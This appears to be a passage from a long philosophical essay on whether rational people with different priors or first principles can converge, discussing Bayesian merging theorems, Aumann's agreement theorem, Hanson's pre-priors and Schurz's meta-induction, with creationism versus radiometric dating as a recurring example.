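As Vanrie and Van Dyck note, Boghossian admits that correct principles would be of little interest if nobody could ever know them. He answers that we are entitled to use the system we already have without first proving it correct, much as Wright thinks we are entitled to our hinges. In his view, we should begin to doubt it only if we meet a real and coherent alternative with an impressive record. Vanrie and Van Dyck object that relativists can agree we are entitled to *use* our system while denying that this entitlement lets us establish that it is the correct one.

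Kusch defends a version of relativism for the sciences. He counts two systems as fundamentally different when it is hard to imagine a rational supporter of one convincing a rational supporter of the other, and when switching between them would feel like a trauma or a revolution in thought. Morton's change of mind seems to have felt much like that, but he did switch, largely because of evidence he already knew how to assess. The pain of changing systems has little to do with whether one of them is more correct.

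Vanrie and Van Dyck claim, more modestly, that a shared tradition may allow more than one equally rational response to something new. They deny that this makes every response rational. It would have been irrational for Bellarmine to ignore the telescope. Their claim about what people could rationally believe in 1616 is plausible, but it doesn't change the fact that the Earth was moving, whether or not anyone could prove it.

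The claim gives little support to present-day creationists. Bellarmine and Galileo had to decide how to treat a kind of evidence their tradition had not foreseen, and both gave reasons. But a person who accepts the Answers Academy statement has decided in advance that any evidence against a young Earth is invalid.

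## Do people who start from different probabilities converge as evidence accumulates?

Someone who believes in a young Earth, but doesn't go as far as the Answers Academy statement, may think an old Earth very improbable but not impossible, and revise that probability as evidence comes in. Mathematicians have proved that two people who start from very different probabilities will come to agree if they keep seeing the same evidence and meet certain conditions. But two people can reason faultlessly, see the same evidence forever and still disagree about a fact, because they started with different views about how far to trust the source of the evidence.

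### Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule, which follows from the axioms of probability, turns a person's prior into a new probability once they have seen some evidence. The rule is easiest to use with odds, which are the probability that the claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio is the probability of this evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false.

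Suppose a sceptic gives a claim one chance in a thousand, which is odds of 1 to 999. An experimenter then gets a result that is twice as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, so the sceptic's odds become 2 to 999. After ten independent results like this, they are 1,024 to 999, or slightly better than even. After twenty, they are about 1,050 to 1.

Someone who started at even odds would have reached about a million to one by then. Their odds would still be 999 times the sceptic's, but both people would be more than 99.9 percent sure.

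Real results are usually mixed. If a test comes out positive two-thirds of the time when the claim is true and one-third of the time when it is false, each positive result doubles the odds and each negative result halves them. The sceptic would then need about thirty tests of a true claim, not ten, to reach even odds. The results also have to be independent, meaning that once we know whether the claim is true, one result doesn't make another more likely. Ten newspapers that copy the same press release provide only one result. Both people also have to agree that each positive result favours the claim by two to one, and people with different first principles often dispute this.

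### The merging theorem

In 1962 David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a much more general result about convergence. It applies when two people watch the same endless stream of data and neither gives a probability of zero to anything the other considers possible, including claims about the whole infinite stream. Each person then gives probability 1 to their forecasts merging, in the sense that the largest difference between their probabilities for any event in the rest of the stream shrinks towards zero.

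QuantEcon's online lecture *Merging of Opinions* illustrates convergence with two people who watch someone flip a biased coin. At first, one expects 11 percent heads and the other 89 percent. After *k* heads in *n* flips, their probabilities for heads on the next flip are (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 9) and (*k* + 8)/(*n* + 9). In a simulation with a coin that lands heads 65 percent of the time, the first 600 flips included 386 heads, so the two forecasts were 63.5 and 64.7 percent.

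They still disagreed more about the distant future. The largest difference between their probabilities for any future event had fallen only from 0.99 to 0.23. For example, their probabilities could differ by 0.23 on whether the long-run share of heads would be above about 64 percent. Mathematicians therefore also study a weaker kind of merging that concerns only the next observation. *Algorithmic randomness and the weak merging of computable probability measures* (Huttegger, Walsh and Zaffora Blando, 2025) traces this weaker kind to Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer.

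The phrase "with probability 1" refers to each person's own probabilities. Both people in the simulation gave a probability of zero to a long-run share of *exactly* 65 percent, as they did to every other exact figure. The theorem therefore does not strictly cover this coin, but QuantEcon uses a different theorem to show that the two forecasts still merge.

In *Convergence of opinions*, Vovk (2023) proves, without relying on either person's probabilities, that either the two forecasts converge or at least one forecaster is discredited. Roughly, he counts a forecaster as discredited if someone betting against the forecasts could win unlimited money without ever risking bankruptcy.

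### Why a prior of zero never moves

Bayesian updating multiplies prior odds by a likelihood ratio, so odds of zero stay at zero. A creationist who gives an old Earth a probability of exactly zero will never raise it, however many meteorites geologists date. The same is true of a geologist who gives a young Earth a probability of zero.

Nielsen and Stewart (2021) argue in *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting* that nobody can always avoid assigning probabilities of zero. Someone who throws an infinitely fine dart at a line has to give nearly every exact point a probability of zero, although the dart will hit one of them. Nielsen and Stewart also note that two people's probabilities can seem close and still fail the theorem's condition. It fails if one person gives a claim a probability of zero and the other gives it one in a million, but not if one gives it 1 percent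 and the other 99 percent.

They then work out what happens when the condition holds for every finite set of observations but not for the infinite stream. Suppose Quentin is certain that a coin is fair. Paula thinks there is a 70 percent chance that it is fair and a 30 percent chance that it lands heads 60 percent of the time. Both think any finite run of flips is possible. But if the share of heads settles at 60 percent, Paula will become sure that the coin is biased, while Quentin will put the extra heads down to luck and keep expecting heads half the time.

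Paula should therefore give a 70 percent chance that their forecasts will merge and a 30 percent chance that they will move as far apart as possible. Nielsen and Stewart prove that people in this position must always expect to end in either consensus or complete polarisation. They conclude that Blackwell and Dubins obtained agreement largely because they assumed a good deal of it at the start.

### How little faith in induction is enough?

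The two people watching the coin had priors that let them learn from experience. The mathematician Ray Solomonoff proposed a much broader prior of this kind in the 1960s. It gives some weight to every computer program that could generate the data and halves that weight for each extra bit of program length, so simpler patterns start out more probable.

A program's length depends on the programming language, so there are many of these *universal* priors. But a program written for one language will run in another with a translator in front of it. If the translators between two languages need at most 100 bits, the probabilities that the two priors give to any data differ by a factor of at most 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. This limit stays the same as data accumulate, and a hundred results that each favour the right hypothesis by two to one are enough to cancel it. So people with different universal priors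 will eventually make nearly the same predictions, if a program can describe the process that produces the data.

This result is less useful in practice. No computer can calculate a universal prior exactly, and with little data the choice of programming language can determine the answer. For example, a creationist could design a language in which "the Earth is 6,000 years old" is one of the shortest programs.

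Yudkowsky goes further in *You only need faith in two things* (2013), a short post on the website LessWrong. He thinks we need to take only two things on faith, and that everything else worth believing follows from one or both. The first is that "induction works" has a prior probability that isn't absurdly tiny. The second is that "some single large ordinal is well-ordered", which means, roughly, that a certain infinite ordering contains no endless descending sequence. Mathematicians can use assumptions like the second to prove that systems of mathematics are consistent.

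A simplified version of a model from the discussion under the post shows how little faith in induction he asks for. Suppose someone is almost sure that a string of ones and zeros comes from a fair coin, so that earlier digits are no guide to later ones. They give only a one-in-a-billion chance to the rival view that the coin has a fixed but unknown bias, which is what Ann thought about the urn. The first 50 digits are then all ones. The chance of this was 1 in 2⁵⁰ on the fair-coin view and 1 in 51 on the rival view. The likelihood ratio is about 22 trillion, which raises their odds on the rival view from one in a billion to about 22,000 to 1.

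A person could resist a lifetime of orderly experience only with a prior on induction so small that even exponentially growing evidence could not overcome it, which Yudkowsky calls "super-exponentially tiny". He adds that his own starting point is not equivalent to assigning a probability of 1 to Christ having died for your sins. This is a fair reply to the parity argument, because someone who only declines to rule induction out can still learn that it fails, while no evidence can lower a probability of 1.

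Readers of the post found a gap, though. Suppose someone is 99 percent sure that the sun will rise every day until a particular date and then stop. No sunrise before that date counts against this belief, because the belief predicts them all. Maxwell's example of a physicist who expects gravity to reverse in 2150 raises the same difficulty.

The critic imagined a person who is 99 percent sure that God will send everyone to hell on 1 January 2050 unless that person enters a monastery, and who therefore gives up everything else to do so. A defender replied that the person will drop the belief once the date has passed, so they can make only a limited number of such mistakes. Yudkowsky's condition does let people like this correct their beliefs eventually, but the correction may come too late to help them, even if they make only one such mistake.

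His list also leaves out Bayes' rule. Another reader objected that none of the argument works unless a person accepts the rule as the right way to revise beliefs.

### A source that may be usually wrong

Two people can also fail to converge when neither has a prior of zero. Suppose A and B have an instrument that displays "yes" or "no" to indicate whether a claim H is true, and they can use it as often as they like. They agree that it is right 90 percent of the time unless someone wired the display backwards, in which case it is wrong 90 percent of the time.

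A starts with a probability of 0.6 for H and 0.9 for the instrument being reliable. B starts with 0.2 and 0.3. Both treat the two questions as independent at the start, so they multiply the probabilities:

| | Share of reports that say H | A's starting probability | B's starting probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| H is true, instrument reliable | 90% | 0.54 | 0.06 |
| H is true, instrument backwards | 10% | 0.06 | 0.14 |
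| H is false, instrument reliable | 10% | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| H is false, instrument backwards | 90% | 0.04 | 0.56 |

In the long run, 90 percent of the reports say H. Only two possibilities fit that: either H is true and the instrument is reliable, or H is false and the instrument is backwards. Even after ten reports, nine of them for H, each of these fits the results 9⁸ times better than the other two, or about 43 million times. A and B can therefore ignore the other two and divide their probability between the ones that are left:

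- A: 0.54 ÷ (0.54 + 0.04) ≈ 0.93
- B: 0.06 ÷ (0.06 + 0.56) ≈ 0.10

Their probabilities started 0.40 apart and are now 0.83 apart. B thought from the start that the instrument was probably backwards, so B treats a report that H is true as evidence *against* H.

This is consistent with Blackwell and Dubins' theorem. A and B's forecasts have merged, as the theorem requires, since both expect 90 percent of future reports to read H. They still disagree about H because the pattern of reports would be the same whether H is true and the instrument is reliable or H is false and the instrument is backwards. In Nielsen and Stewart's statement of the theorem, the evidence must be *complete*, meaning that it eventually settles every question the two people are considering, but these reports never settle whether H is true.

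Backwards wiring is an unusual fault. People more often suspect that a source would give the same answer whatever the truth was. Suppose a faulty instrument reports H 90 percent of the time whether or not H is true. With the same starting probabilities, the reports then raise A's probability for H to 0.94 and B's to about 0.26, but B's will go no higher however many reports there are. A creationist who thinks God created rocks with their present lead ratios is in B's position, though he may think the fault much more probable than B does.

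### Checking the source

A and B can settle their disagreement by testing the instrument on something else. Suppose they try three questions whose answers both already know, and it gets all three right. That result is 9³, or 729, times as likely if the instrument is reliable as if it is backwards. B's odds on H, which were 0.06 to 0.56, become about 78 to 1, a probability of nearly 0.99, and A's become about 10,000 to 1. If the instrument had got all three wrong, both would have concluded that H is probably false. So they can reach agreement without either first having to accept the other's view of H.

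Geologists have similarly tested radiometric dating against a known date. In 1997 they used argon isotopes to date volcanic material from the eruption of Vesuvius in AD 79 and got an age of about 1,925 years, within a decade of the true figure. This is good evidence for the method if its reliability carries over to older rocks. A creationist who thinks that decay was much faster during the flood can accept the date for Vesuvius and deny that it has any bearing on the ages of meteorites. The test restores agreement only between people who think the known and disputed cases are alike in the relevant way.

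Comparing different sources can also help, especially when the answer is a number. Suppose B thinks that each of three dating methods has only a 30 percent chance of working, and that a method that fails is equally likely to give any of 100 dates. All three methods give the same date. If that date is correct, the chance that each method would report it is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.01 = 0.307. If it is wrong, the chance is only 0.007. With three independent methods, the likelihood ratio is (0.307 ÷ 0.007)³, or about 84,000. B may therefore have to accept the date despite distrusting each method, unless B thinks that something could make them all fail in the same way.

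This is why Patterson's three methods for dating meteorites are much more persuasive together than any one alone. It also explains why defenders of a young Earth tend to propose a common cause for all the old dates, such as a period of rapid decay.

### How much doubt does it take?

Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016), in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning*, prove that disagreement can last even when doubts about the evidence are smaller than B's.

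Suppose two people see the same long series of test results. One expects almost exactly 70 percent of the results to be positive if a claim is true and 30 percent if it is false. The other expects 75 and 25 percent. Each also allows a minute chance that the tests are uninformative, in which case any share of positives could come up whether or not the claim is true. Before the tests, one gives the claim a probability of one-third and the other gives it two-thirds.

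If 70 percent of the results are positive, the first person becomes almost certain that the claim is true. The second person had nearly ruled out that share, so their best explanation is that the tests are uninformative, and they go back to their prior. Both know this in advance, so each is almost certain that they will learn the truth and that the other person won't. Whatever the share of positives, their final probabilities will be roughly a third apart or more.

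Acemoglu and colleagues show that this problem is general. In the standard model, people know how often each kind of result occurs if the claim is true and if it is false, and they eventually agree. But for every such model, there is a way to add vanishingly small doubt about those frequencies that leaves both people nearly certain that they will disagree substantially and permanently.

People can reasonably treat a surprising result as a sign that the tests are unreliable. An inspector who finds radioactive residue at three sites in a country will suspect a secret weapons programme. If the residue turns up in every building, the inspector will start to suspect that the detector is faulty.

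The theorem shows that small doubts *can* have this effect, not that they always do. In one family of examples, the outcome depends largely on how improbable a person considers large surprises. If the doubts follow a bell curve, which makes large surprises extremely improbable, the final disagreement disappears as the doubts shrink. If they follow a distribution with fatter tails, a substantial disagreement remains. People who aren't sure which model to use often end up with fat-tailed distributions because they average over several models.

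The two people may also agree for a long time before they separate. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that if the doubts are small enough, the two people's beliefs will stay close for as long as one likes after enough early results. This matters more in practice than what would happen with infinitely many results, since nobody collects that many. It gives little reason to expect agreement when the doubts are large from the start, as they are between the geologist and the creationist.

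Suen (2025), in *Biased Information and Opinion Polarisation*, shows that disagreement can also persist when people are unsure how biased a public source is and start with different views about that bias. *The Fragility of Social Learning with Noisy Messages* (2026) finds that people who hear about the evidence from others can end up with different beliefs even if they start with the same prior. This can happen when they don't know how much the messages were distorted on the way, because some people are further from the original sources than others. Most people with an opinion about the age of the Earth rely on such secondhand reports, since they have never used a mass spectrometer or read Genesis in Hebrew.

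### When the same evidence moves people apart

A and B moved in opposite directions after seeing the same reports. If they had agreed on the likelihood ratio, the reports would have multiplied both their odds by the same number, so they would have moved the same way. Nielsen and Stewart prove that shared evidence moves two people further apart on a claim, lowering the lower probability and raising the higher, exactly when the likelihood ratio is below 1 for the person with the lower probability and above 1 for the other. A thinks a report of H is about 4.6 times as likely if H is true as if it is false, while B thinks it is about half as likely. The first report therefore raises A's probability from 0.60 to 0.87 and lowers B's from 0.20 to 0.11.

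Nielsen and Stewart also give an example in which shared evidence turns agreement into disagreement. One person gives a claim G a probability of 0.1, and another gives it 0.9. Before the toss of a fair coin that has nothing to do with G, both give a probability of one-half to "either G is true and the coin lands heads, or G is false and it lands tails". When they see the coin land heads, their probabilities for this combined claim become 0.1 and 0.9. They had agreed about the combined claim only because neither knew how the coin would land, so the toss exposed their existing disagreement about G rather than creating a new one.

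In *Bayesian Polarization*, Danenberg (2025) asks when people can move apart on several questions at once. In his example, one person leans liberal on economic policy and on immigration, with a probability of 5/8 for the liberal answer to each. The other leans conservative to the same degree. They then learn that the right answers are either both liberal or both conservative, but not which. The first person's probability for each liberal answer rises to 3/4, and the second person's falls from 3/8 to 1/4.

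For two yes-or-no questions, Danenberg proves that this is essentially the only kind of public evidence that can make people's beliefs about both diverge permanently. A and B fit the pattern because they learned from the reports that H is true if and only if the instrument is reliable, and A became more confident of both while B became less confident of both. Something similar may happen in wider disputes. When people learn that the claims of a young Earth and the authority of scripture are either both right or both wrong, those who leaned toward both may become surer of them, and those who doubted both may become surer that both are wrong.

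Such models can explain only so much, because a standard Bayesian can never expect evidence to raise their confidence on average. Before the first report, A thought there was a 58 percent chance that most reports would support H, which would raise A's probability to 0.93, and a 42 percent chance that most would support the opposite, which would lower it to 0.14. The weighted average is 0.6, where A began.

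Real people can often predict which way their opinions will shift. Dorst argues in *Polarization is Not (Standard) Bayesian* that this happens when people sort themselves into like-minded groups, and that the usual rational models cannot account for it. So the fact that perfect reasoners could come to disagree more doesn't show that real opponents have reasoned perfectly.

### Aumann's agreement theorem

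Blackwell and Dubins considered people with different priors who see the same evidence. In 1976 the mathematician Robert Aumann proved a result about people who have the same prior but see different evidence. If their current probabilities for an event are common knowledge, those probabilities must be equal. Something is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

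People can reach this point just by announcing their probabilities in turn. For example, someone draws a number from 1 to 9 at random, and Fay and Gus want to know whether it is either 3 or 4. The number is 1. A referee tells Fay whether it is in 1–3, 4–6 or 7–9, and tells Gus whether it is in 1–4, in 5–8, or is 9. Each knows the other's three possible hints, but not which one the other received.

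1. Fay knows that the number is 1, 2 or 3, so she announces a probability of 1/3. She would have announced 0 for 7–9, so Gus can rule those numbers out.
2. Gus knows that it is 1, 2, 3 or 4, and announces 1/2. Fay can now tell that his hint was 1–4, because with the only other hint still possible, 5–8, he would have announced 0.
3. Fay announces 1/3 again. If the number had been 4, she would now have known it and announced 1. So Gus can rule out 4, and he changes his answer to 1/3.

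They now agree, although neither has told the other their hint. *Delta-Epsilon-Common Knowledge and Quantitative Agreement Theorems* (2026) credits John Geanakoplos and Heraklis Polemarchakis with the first general theorem about such exchanges. Aumann's result also holds when its assumptions are loosened somewhat. In *Common p-Belief with Plausibility Measures*, Pacuit and Yang (2025) describe versions for other models of belief, and a version in which people who nearly have common knowledge of each other's probabilities must have similar probabilities.

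But the theorem assumes a common prior. If Fay had thought that the referee favoured low numbers, Gus could not have worked out her hint from her announcement without knowing she thought so, and they might never have agreed. The geologist and the creationist start from different priors, so each can know exactly how confident the other is and still disagree.

A group of people may have no possible shared prior even if every pair of them does. *Topological Obstructions to Shared Priors* (2025) studies when different people's beliefs could all have come from one prior by learning different things. Suppose three people have each narrowed a question down to two answers. The first thinks *x* is twice as likely as *y*, the second thinks *y* is twice as likely as *z*, and the third thinks *z* is twice as likely as *x*. Any two of them could have started from the same prior, but all three could not,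 because *x* would have to be eight times as likely as itself.

### Where do priors come from?

It therefore matters whether people can reasonably have different priors. Aumann thought that rational people with the same information should have the same beliefs, but many theorists disagree. The economist Robin Hanson tries to answer the question by examining how people got their priors.

*Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes* (Hanson, 2006) starts from cases in which a prior has a bad origin. If you learned that you were convinced that fleas sing because an experimenter had altered your brain, it would be irrational to stay convinced. Similarly, if you had inherited a gene for optimism and your sister had not, that would be a poor reason to be more optimistic than she is.

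Hanson makes this precise by imagining that each person, before having a prior, has a *pre-prior*, which assigns probabilities to both how the world might be and which priors people might end up with. His main condition, *pre-rationality*, is that a person's actual prior should match what their pre-prior implies once they learn who received which prior.

In his example, two astronomers have seen the same data, but one gives a 70 percent probability to the universe being infinite and the other gives it 30 percent. Suppose the first astronomer thinks they could just as easily have received each other's priors, whatever the size of the universe. Then who received which prior is no evidence about the universe, so the first astronomer's pre-prior should give an infinite universe the same probability either way. But pre-rationality requires that probability to be 70 percent with the actual priors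 and 30 percent if the priors had been swapped. Both can't hold, so the astronomer must give up the assumption about swapping or change the prior.

To keep the prior, the astronomer must believe that it came from a process that tracks the truth about the universe, and that the other astronomer's prior did not, except to the extent that it varied with the first astronomer's. Ordinary genetics doesn't support this belief, since siblings inherit their genes by the same random process, and neither do the usual theories of how children pick up beliefs from adults. In a later blog post, *Rationality Requires Common Priors*, Hanson sums up the belief as "my prior had special origins".

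The argument applies directly to religious disagreement. A creationist whose parents taught him that Genesis is literal history may admit that he would believe something else if he had grown up elsewhere. On Hanson's view, he then needs a reason to think that his upbringing was more likely than others to lead to the truth. A geologist who trusts observation over scripture only because her parents did needs such a reason too.

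A believer who follows Plantinga can answer that God gave him a reliable way of knowing and that other people's sense of God is damaged or mistaken. This is a claim to special origins, so it meets Hanson's condition. His answer turns a disagreement about the age of the Earth into one about the causes of people's beliefs. That may be progress, because psychologists and historians can investigate some of those causes, as Maitzen did when he compared Saudi Arabia with Thailand. But the believer and the atheist already disagree about whether God was involved in them.

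One can also question pre-rationality itself. Nobody has ever had a pre-prior, and anyone who tries to imagine one has to use their current beliefs. If they believe that their own prior came from a better process, pre-rationality does not require them to give up that prior. Hanson's argument is strongest against people who already accept that chance played the same role in forming their priors and their opponents'. Even they would still have to decide what the shared prior should be, because the argument shows only that their priors should match.

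## Can a track record decide between rival methods?

People who can't agree on priors might still agree to judge their methods by results. If an oracle and a physicist have both made predictions for years, we can ask which has been right more often. Hume's problem applies here, because past success is a reason to trust a method only if the future will resemble the past. The philosopher Gerhard Schurz tries to avoid this problem with a theorem from machine learning that assumes nothing about the future. People with very different worldviews can accept the theorem, but they must also agree on what each method predicted and what then happened, which limits the disputes it can settle.

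### Reichenbach's argument

In 1938 the German philosopher Hans Reichenbach conceded that nobody can show that induction will work, but argued that if any method of prediction works, induction will. *Crossing Levels* (Henderson, 2023) quotes his comparison with a doctor who doesn't know whether an operation will save a patient, but knows that nothing else could. The patient has a good reason to have the operation.

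Reichenbach's rule of induction was to expect an event to happen as often in future as it has so far. If it has rained on 60 percent of days, the rule predicts rain on 60 percent of future days. Sterkenburg sets out the argument for this rule in *The Meta-Inductive Justification of Induction*. If the share of rainy days settles down in the long run, anyone who follows the rule will eventually get close to the right figure. Otherwise, there is no right figure for any method to find.

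One problem is that infinitely many other rules also reach the right figure eventually, including some that give absurd forecasts for a very long time before that. Pitts (2023) asks in *Does Meta-induction Justify Induction* why we should trust science now if it will only start to outperform fortune-telling in a million years.

A more serious problem is that a method can succeed even when the share never settles. Suppose there is one rainy day, then two dry days, four rainy ones, eight dry ones, and so on. The share of rainy days swings between about one-third and two-thirds forever, but a real clairvoyant, or anyone who spots the pattern, could predict every day correctly. Reichenbach replied that people who use induction would notice the clairvoyant's success and expect it to continue, but he never showed that they could always do about as well by following his rule.

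### How meta-induction works

Schurz distinguishes two kinds of induction. Ordinary induction, which he calls object-induction, generalises about events such as rain. Meta-induction means choosing or weighting methods of prediction by their past success.

*In Search for Optimal Methods* (Schurz, 2023) describes the process as a game. In each round, every method produces a number between 0 and 1, such as a probability of rain. Each method is then assigned a loss, which might be the distance between its forecast and the outcome, counting rain as 1 and no rain as 0. A forecast of 0.8 has a loss of 0.2 if it rains and 0.8 if it stays dry. The meta-inductivist hears the other forecasts before making their own.

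Bakshi (2025), in *Identification and Indetermination in the Meta-Inductive Approach to Induction*, explains a simple version, which has three steps:

1. Work out every method's average score so far, and your own. The score for a round is 1 minus the loss.
2. Give each method a weight equal to its lead over you, or zero if it is behind you.
3. Predict the weighted average of the methods' forecasts.

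Suppose a weather forecaster has an average score of 0.8, an oracle 0.7 and a man who guesses 0.5. The meta-inductivist has 0.6. The forecaster leads the meta-inductivist by 0.2 and the oracle leads by 0.1, so the forecaster gets two-thirds of the weight, the oracle one-third and the guesser none. If the forecaster gives rain a probability of 0.9 and the oracle 0.3, the meta-inductivist gives it 0.7.

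The simpler policy of copying whichever method has done best can go badly wrong, as Schurz shows in his lecture notes, *Metainduction* (2020). Suppose that whichever of two advisers you follow is always wrong, while the other is right. You would be wrong every time, even though at least one of the advisers would be right at least half the time. Schurz compares this to the stock market in a bubble. A meta-inductivist who averages the two advisers' predictions can't be fooled so easily.

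### What the theorem guarantees

Schurz prefers a version with exponential weights. If a method's total loss so far is L, its weight is proportional to e^(−ηL), where η is a positive number that controls how fast the weights respond to losses. For m methods and a game of n rounds, the standard choice is η = √(8 ln m ÷ n). The meta-inductivist's average loss then exceeds that of the best method by at most

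√(ln m ÷ 2n).

With two methods and 1,000 rounds, this bound is about 0.019. So a person who had no idea whether to trust the forecaster or the oracle would lose at most about 19 points more over 1,000 days than whichever turned out better. Schurz's own version doesn't require knowing the length of the game in advance, and its bound is 1.77 × √(ln m ÷ n), or about 0.047 here.

The proof follows the total weight of all the methods. Each starts with a weight of 1, so the total is m. If the best method ends with a loss of L\*, its weight alone is e^(−ηL\*), and the total can't be smaller than that. But whenever the meta-inductivist suffers a loss, the methods that led them astray lose weight too. If the meta-inductivist's total loss is M, one can show that the final total is at most m × e^(−ηM + nη²/8). Putting the two limits together gives

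M − L\* ≤ (ln m ÷ η) + (nη ÷ 8).

The standard choice of η makes the right-hand side as small as possible, and dividing by n gives the bound.

The guarantee has several conditions:

- There are finitely many methods.
- The methods are *accessible*, meaning that the meta-inductivist can hear their predictions in time and keep track of their results.
- The loss is bounded, here between 0 and 1, so that no single mistake can be ruinous.
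- The loss is convex, meaning that the loss from an average of two forecasts is never more than the average of their losses.

The meta-inductivist must also be free to hedge. If everyone has to answer yes or no, any single method could be wrong in every round, while one of "always yes" and "always no" would be right at least half the time. Schurz's solution is for a group of meta-inductivists to split their answers in proportion to the weights and share the results.

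None of these conditions concerns how the events come about. They could be regular or chaotic, or a demon could choose them to make predictions fail. But the theorem doesn't promise success, because if every available method predicts badly, the meta-inductivist will too.

Adding unlikely candidates also raises the bound only slightly, because the bound depends on the logarithm of the number of methods. A physicist who adds 999 oracles to the pool raises the bound for 1,000 rounds only to 0.059. If one of the oracles really can predict, the physicist will soon benefit from it.

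### Why opponents could both accept it

The physicist and a believer in oracles can both accept this theorem without giving up a first principle, since it doesn't require the physicist to admit that oracles work or the believer to admit that nature is uniform. They can put both methods in the pool and see which one ends up with the weight, and neither needs to understand the other's method to do this.

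Schurz's *Hume's problem solved* (2019) has a section on fundamental disagreement, and openness to unfamiliar worldviews is central to his case. Pitts quotes his requirement that a justification of induction not presuppose a worldview that excludes clairvoyance or "spiritual connection with an omniscient God". Such a worldview depends on induction, so presupposing it would make the argument circular. In an earlier paper, Schurz added that excluding these possibilities from the start would prevent constructive conversation with people who believe in them.

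Judging methods by their track records partly answers Lynch's worry that each side can defend its method only by using it. The case for meta-induction rests on a mathematical proof, and scoring predictions requires only eyesight, memory and arithmetic, which both sides trust. People who consult an oracle, as in Wittgenstein's example, would judge it by whether its own predictions came true, not by the standards of physics.

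Schurz then claims that, in the actual world, ordinary inductive methods have so far predicted events much better than prophecy, astrology or guesswork, so a meta-inductivist should favour them. If an oracle overtook them, the meta-inductivist would switch to it. Schurz regards this argument as a non-circular justification of ordinary induction, because a proof already supports favouring what has worked. Bakshi points out that Schurz spends less than two pages of his long book on this step, and it has turned out to be the weakest part of the argument.

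### New methods

People keep inventing methods, and nobody can score a new one on events that happened before it existed. Sterkenburg argues in *The Metainductive Justification of Induction: The Pool of Strategies* (2019) that Schurz's argument therefore needs a guarantee that still holds as new methods are added.

Schurz credits every newcomer with the meta-inductivist's own score up to that point. This seems fair, because the earlier events may have been unusually easy or hard to predict. The guarantee still holds in the long run, as long as the number of methods grows more slowly than exponentially, but Schurz's bound can shrink slowly. If one new prophet appeared every day, it would be about 0.15 after 1,000 days and 0.007 after a million days, which is more than 2,700 years.

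### From meta-induction to ordinary induction

Sterkenburg also argues that a good record can justify relying on ordinary induction only for now, not as a general policy. Schurz (2024), in *Meta-inductive Justification of Inductive Generalizations*, accepts that later evidence could always overturn the verdict, but replies that the same is true of any scientific theory. He gives more weight to the complaint that the theorem covers only the next event, and extends the method to predictions about the distant future. He concedes that laws meant to hold forever need further principles.

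Henderson denies that the justification extends to ordinary induction, even for now. The meta-inductivist's forecast is a mixture of different methods' forecasts, so ordinary induction could have the best record without supplying most of the mixture. Sterkenburg had suggested a stronger premise, that ordinary induction has done so much better than its rivals that its forecast nearly matches the meta-inductivist's. Henderson replies that this isn't enough either. If a careful scientist and someone who tossed a coin both predict rain, their agreement doesn't justify forecasting by coin toss.

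One could object that ordinary induction and meta-induction don't agree by accident, since the meta-inductivist follows ordinary induction *because* of its record. Henderson thinks this gets the relation backwards. Meta-induction does well by borrowing from ordinary induction. Ordinary induction does well, if it does, because of how the world is structured, which the theorem doesn't cover.

She seems to be correct that Schurz has not shown that ordinary induction is justified in its own right. But this matters more for answering Hume than for settling a dispute. The physicist and the believer can agree to follow meta-induction, and they will make the same forecast if they use the same weighting rule, methods and record. They don't need to agree that ordinary induction deserves trust apart from its record.

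### What counts as induction?

To check induction's record, people first have to know which predictions to count. Bakshi calls this the identification problem. Induction works very well for sunrises and electron masses, but gives little useful guidance about stock prices. If people counted only the areas where it works, it would succeed by definition.

Schurz and Paul Thorn suggested using Norton's theory that good inductions depend on local facts. Bakshi objects that the two accounts can disagree. For example, Marie Curie inferred that radium chloride has the same crystalline form as barium chloride. On Norton's theory this was a good inference because a known fact about crystals supported it. But it had no impressive track record, so a meta-inductivist of the time would not have singled it out.

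The identification problem causes less trouble in an actual dispute, where people can compare particular methods instead of induction in general. They can compare a weather service with an oracle by looking at the two sets of forecasts, without having to define induction.

### Methods with identical records

Bakshi's other objection, the indetermination problem, is harder to avoid. A method could match ordinary induction in every prediction so far but predict the opposite tomorrow. Philosophers call such methods Goodman methods, after Nelson Goodman, who invented such examples. A method like this has the same record as ordinary induction, so the meta-inductivist must give them the same weight. Maxwell's believer in a reversal of gravity in 2150 uses a method of this kind.

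Schurz replies that nobody uses such methods, so they have no actual record. He also suggests leaving them out of the pool because they are more complicated than ordinary methods. Bakshi fairly objects that preferring simple methods already assumes something about the world, and Schurz had promised to do without such assumptions.

Schurz's best reply is a mathematical result about Goodman methods, which switch between basic methods such as "expect the pattern to continue" and "expect it to break". One form of meta-induction tracks only the basic methods, but in the long run does as well as any combination of them, provided that the number of switches grows more slowly than the number of rounds. So someone who ignores Goodman methods won't fall far behind for long if one of them proves correct. This limits the damage after a switch, but gives no reason to think that the switch won't come tomorrow.

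Schurz is nearly right that nobody uses such methods, but creationists who believe in a past period of rapid radioactive decay hold a view with the same structure. They place the switch before anyone was measuring decay, so their forecasts of decay rates match the geologist's and get the same score. Because a track record can't separate the two views, the geologist has to rely on other evidence, such as the heat that so much decay would have produced.

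### When people dispute the record

Schurz's meta-inductivist remembers every past prediction and outcome, but real people remember very little of the past and rely on other people's reports for the rest. Pitts argues that this causes trouble in the very disputes that matter most. Everyone agrees that induction has usually worked, and religious believers rely on it all the time, but many of them think that prophets have sometimes done better than induction.

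Some ancient believers tested their prophets much as Schurz recommends. According to the Greek historian Herodotus, King Croesus of Lydia sent messengers to several oracles to ask, on the hundredth day, what he was doing at that moment. That day he boiled a tortoise and a lamb together, which he thought nobody could guess. The oracle at Delphi got it right, and Croesus trusted it from then on. Later, the Stoic philosopher Chrysippus collected many answers from oracles as evidence that divination worked.

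Pitts finds the same reasoning in the Hebrew Bible. God promised Abraham and Sarah a son when Sarah was past childbearing, and Isaac was born. When God later told Abraham to sacrifice Isaac, Abraham could reason that God's promise of descendants through Isaac had already proved more reliable than ordinary experience. Schurz reads the story as one of plain obedience, but agrees that Moses appealed to a track record when he urged the Israelites to trust God to give them Canaan.

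Pitts asks how a follower of Schurz can know that these events never happened. If the reason is that dead people never rise and women past childbearing never conceive, the follower has used ordinary induction to reject the reports that count against it. The remaining record therefore can't serve as independent support for induction.

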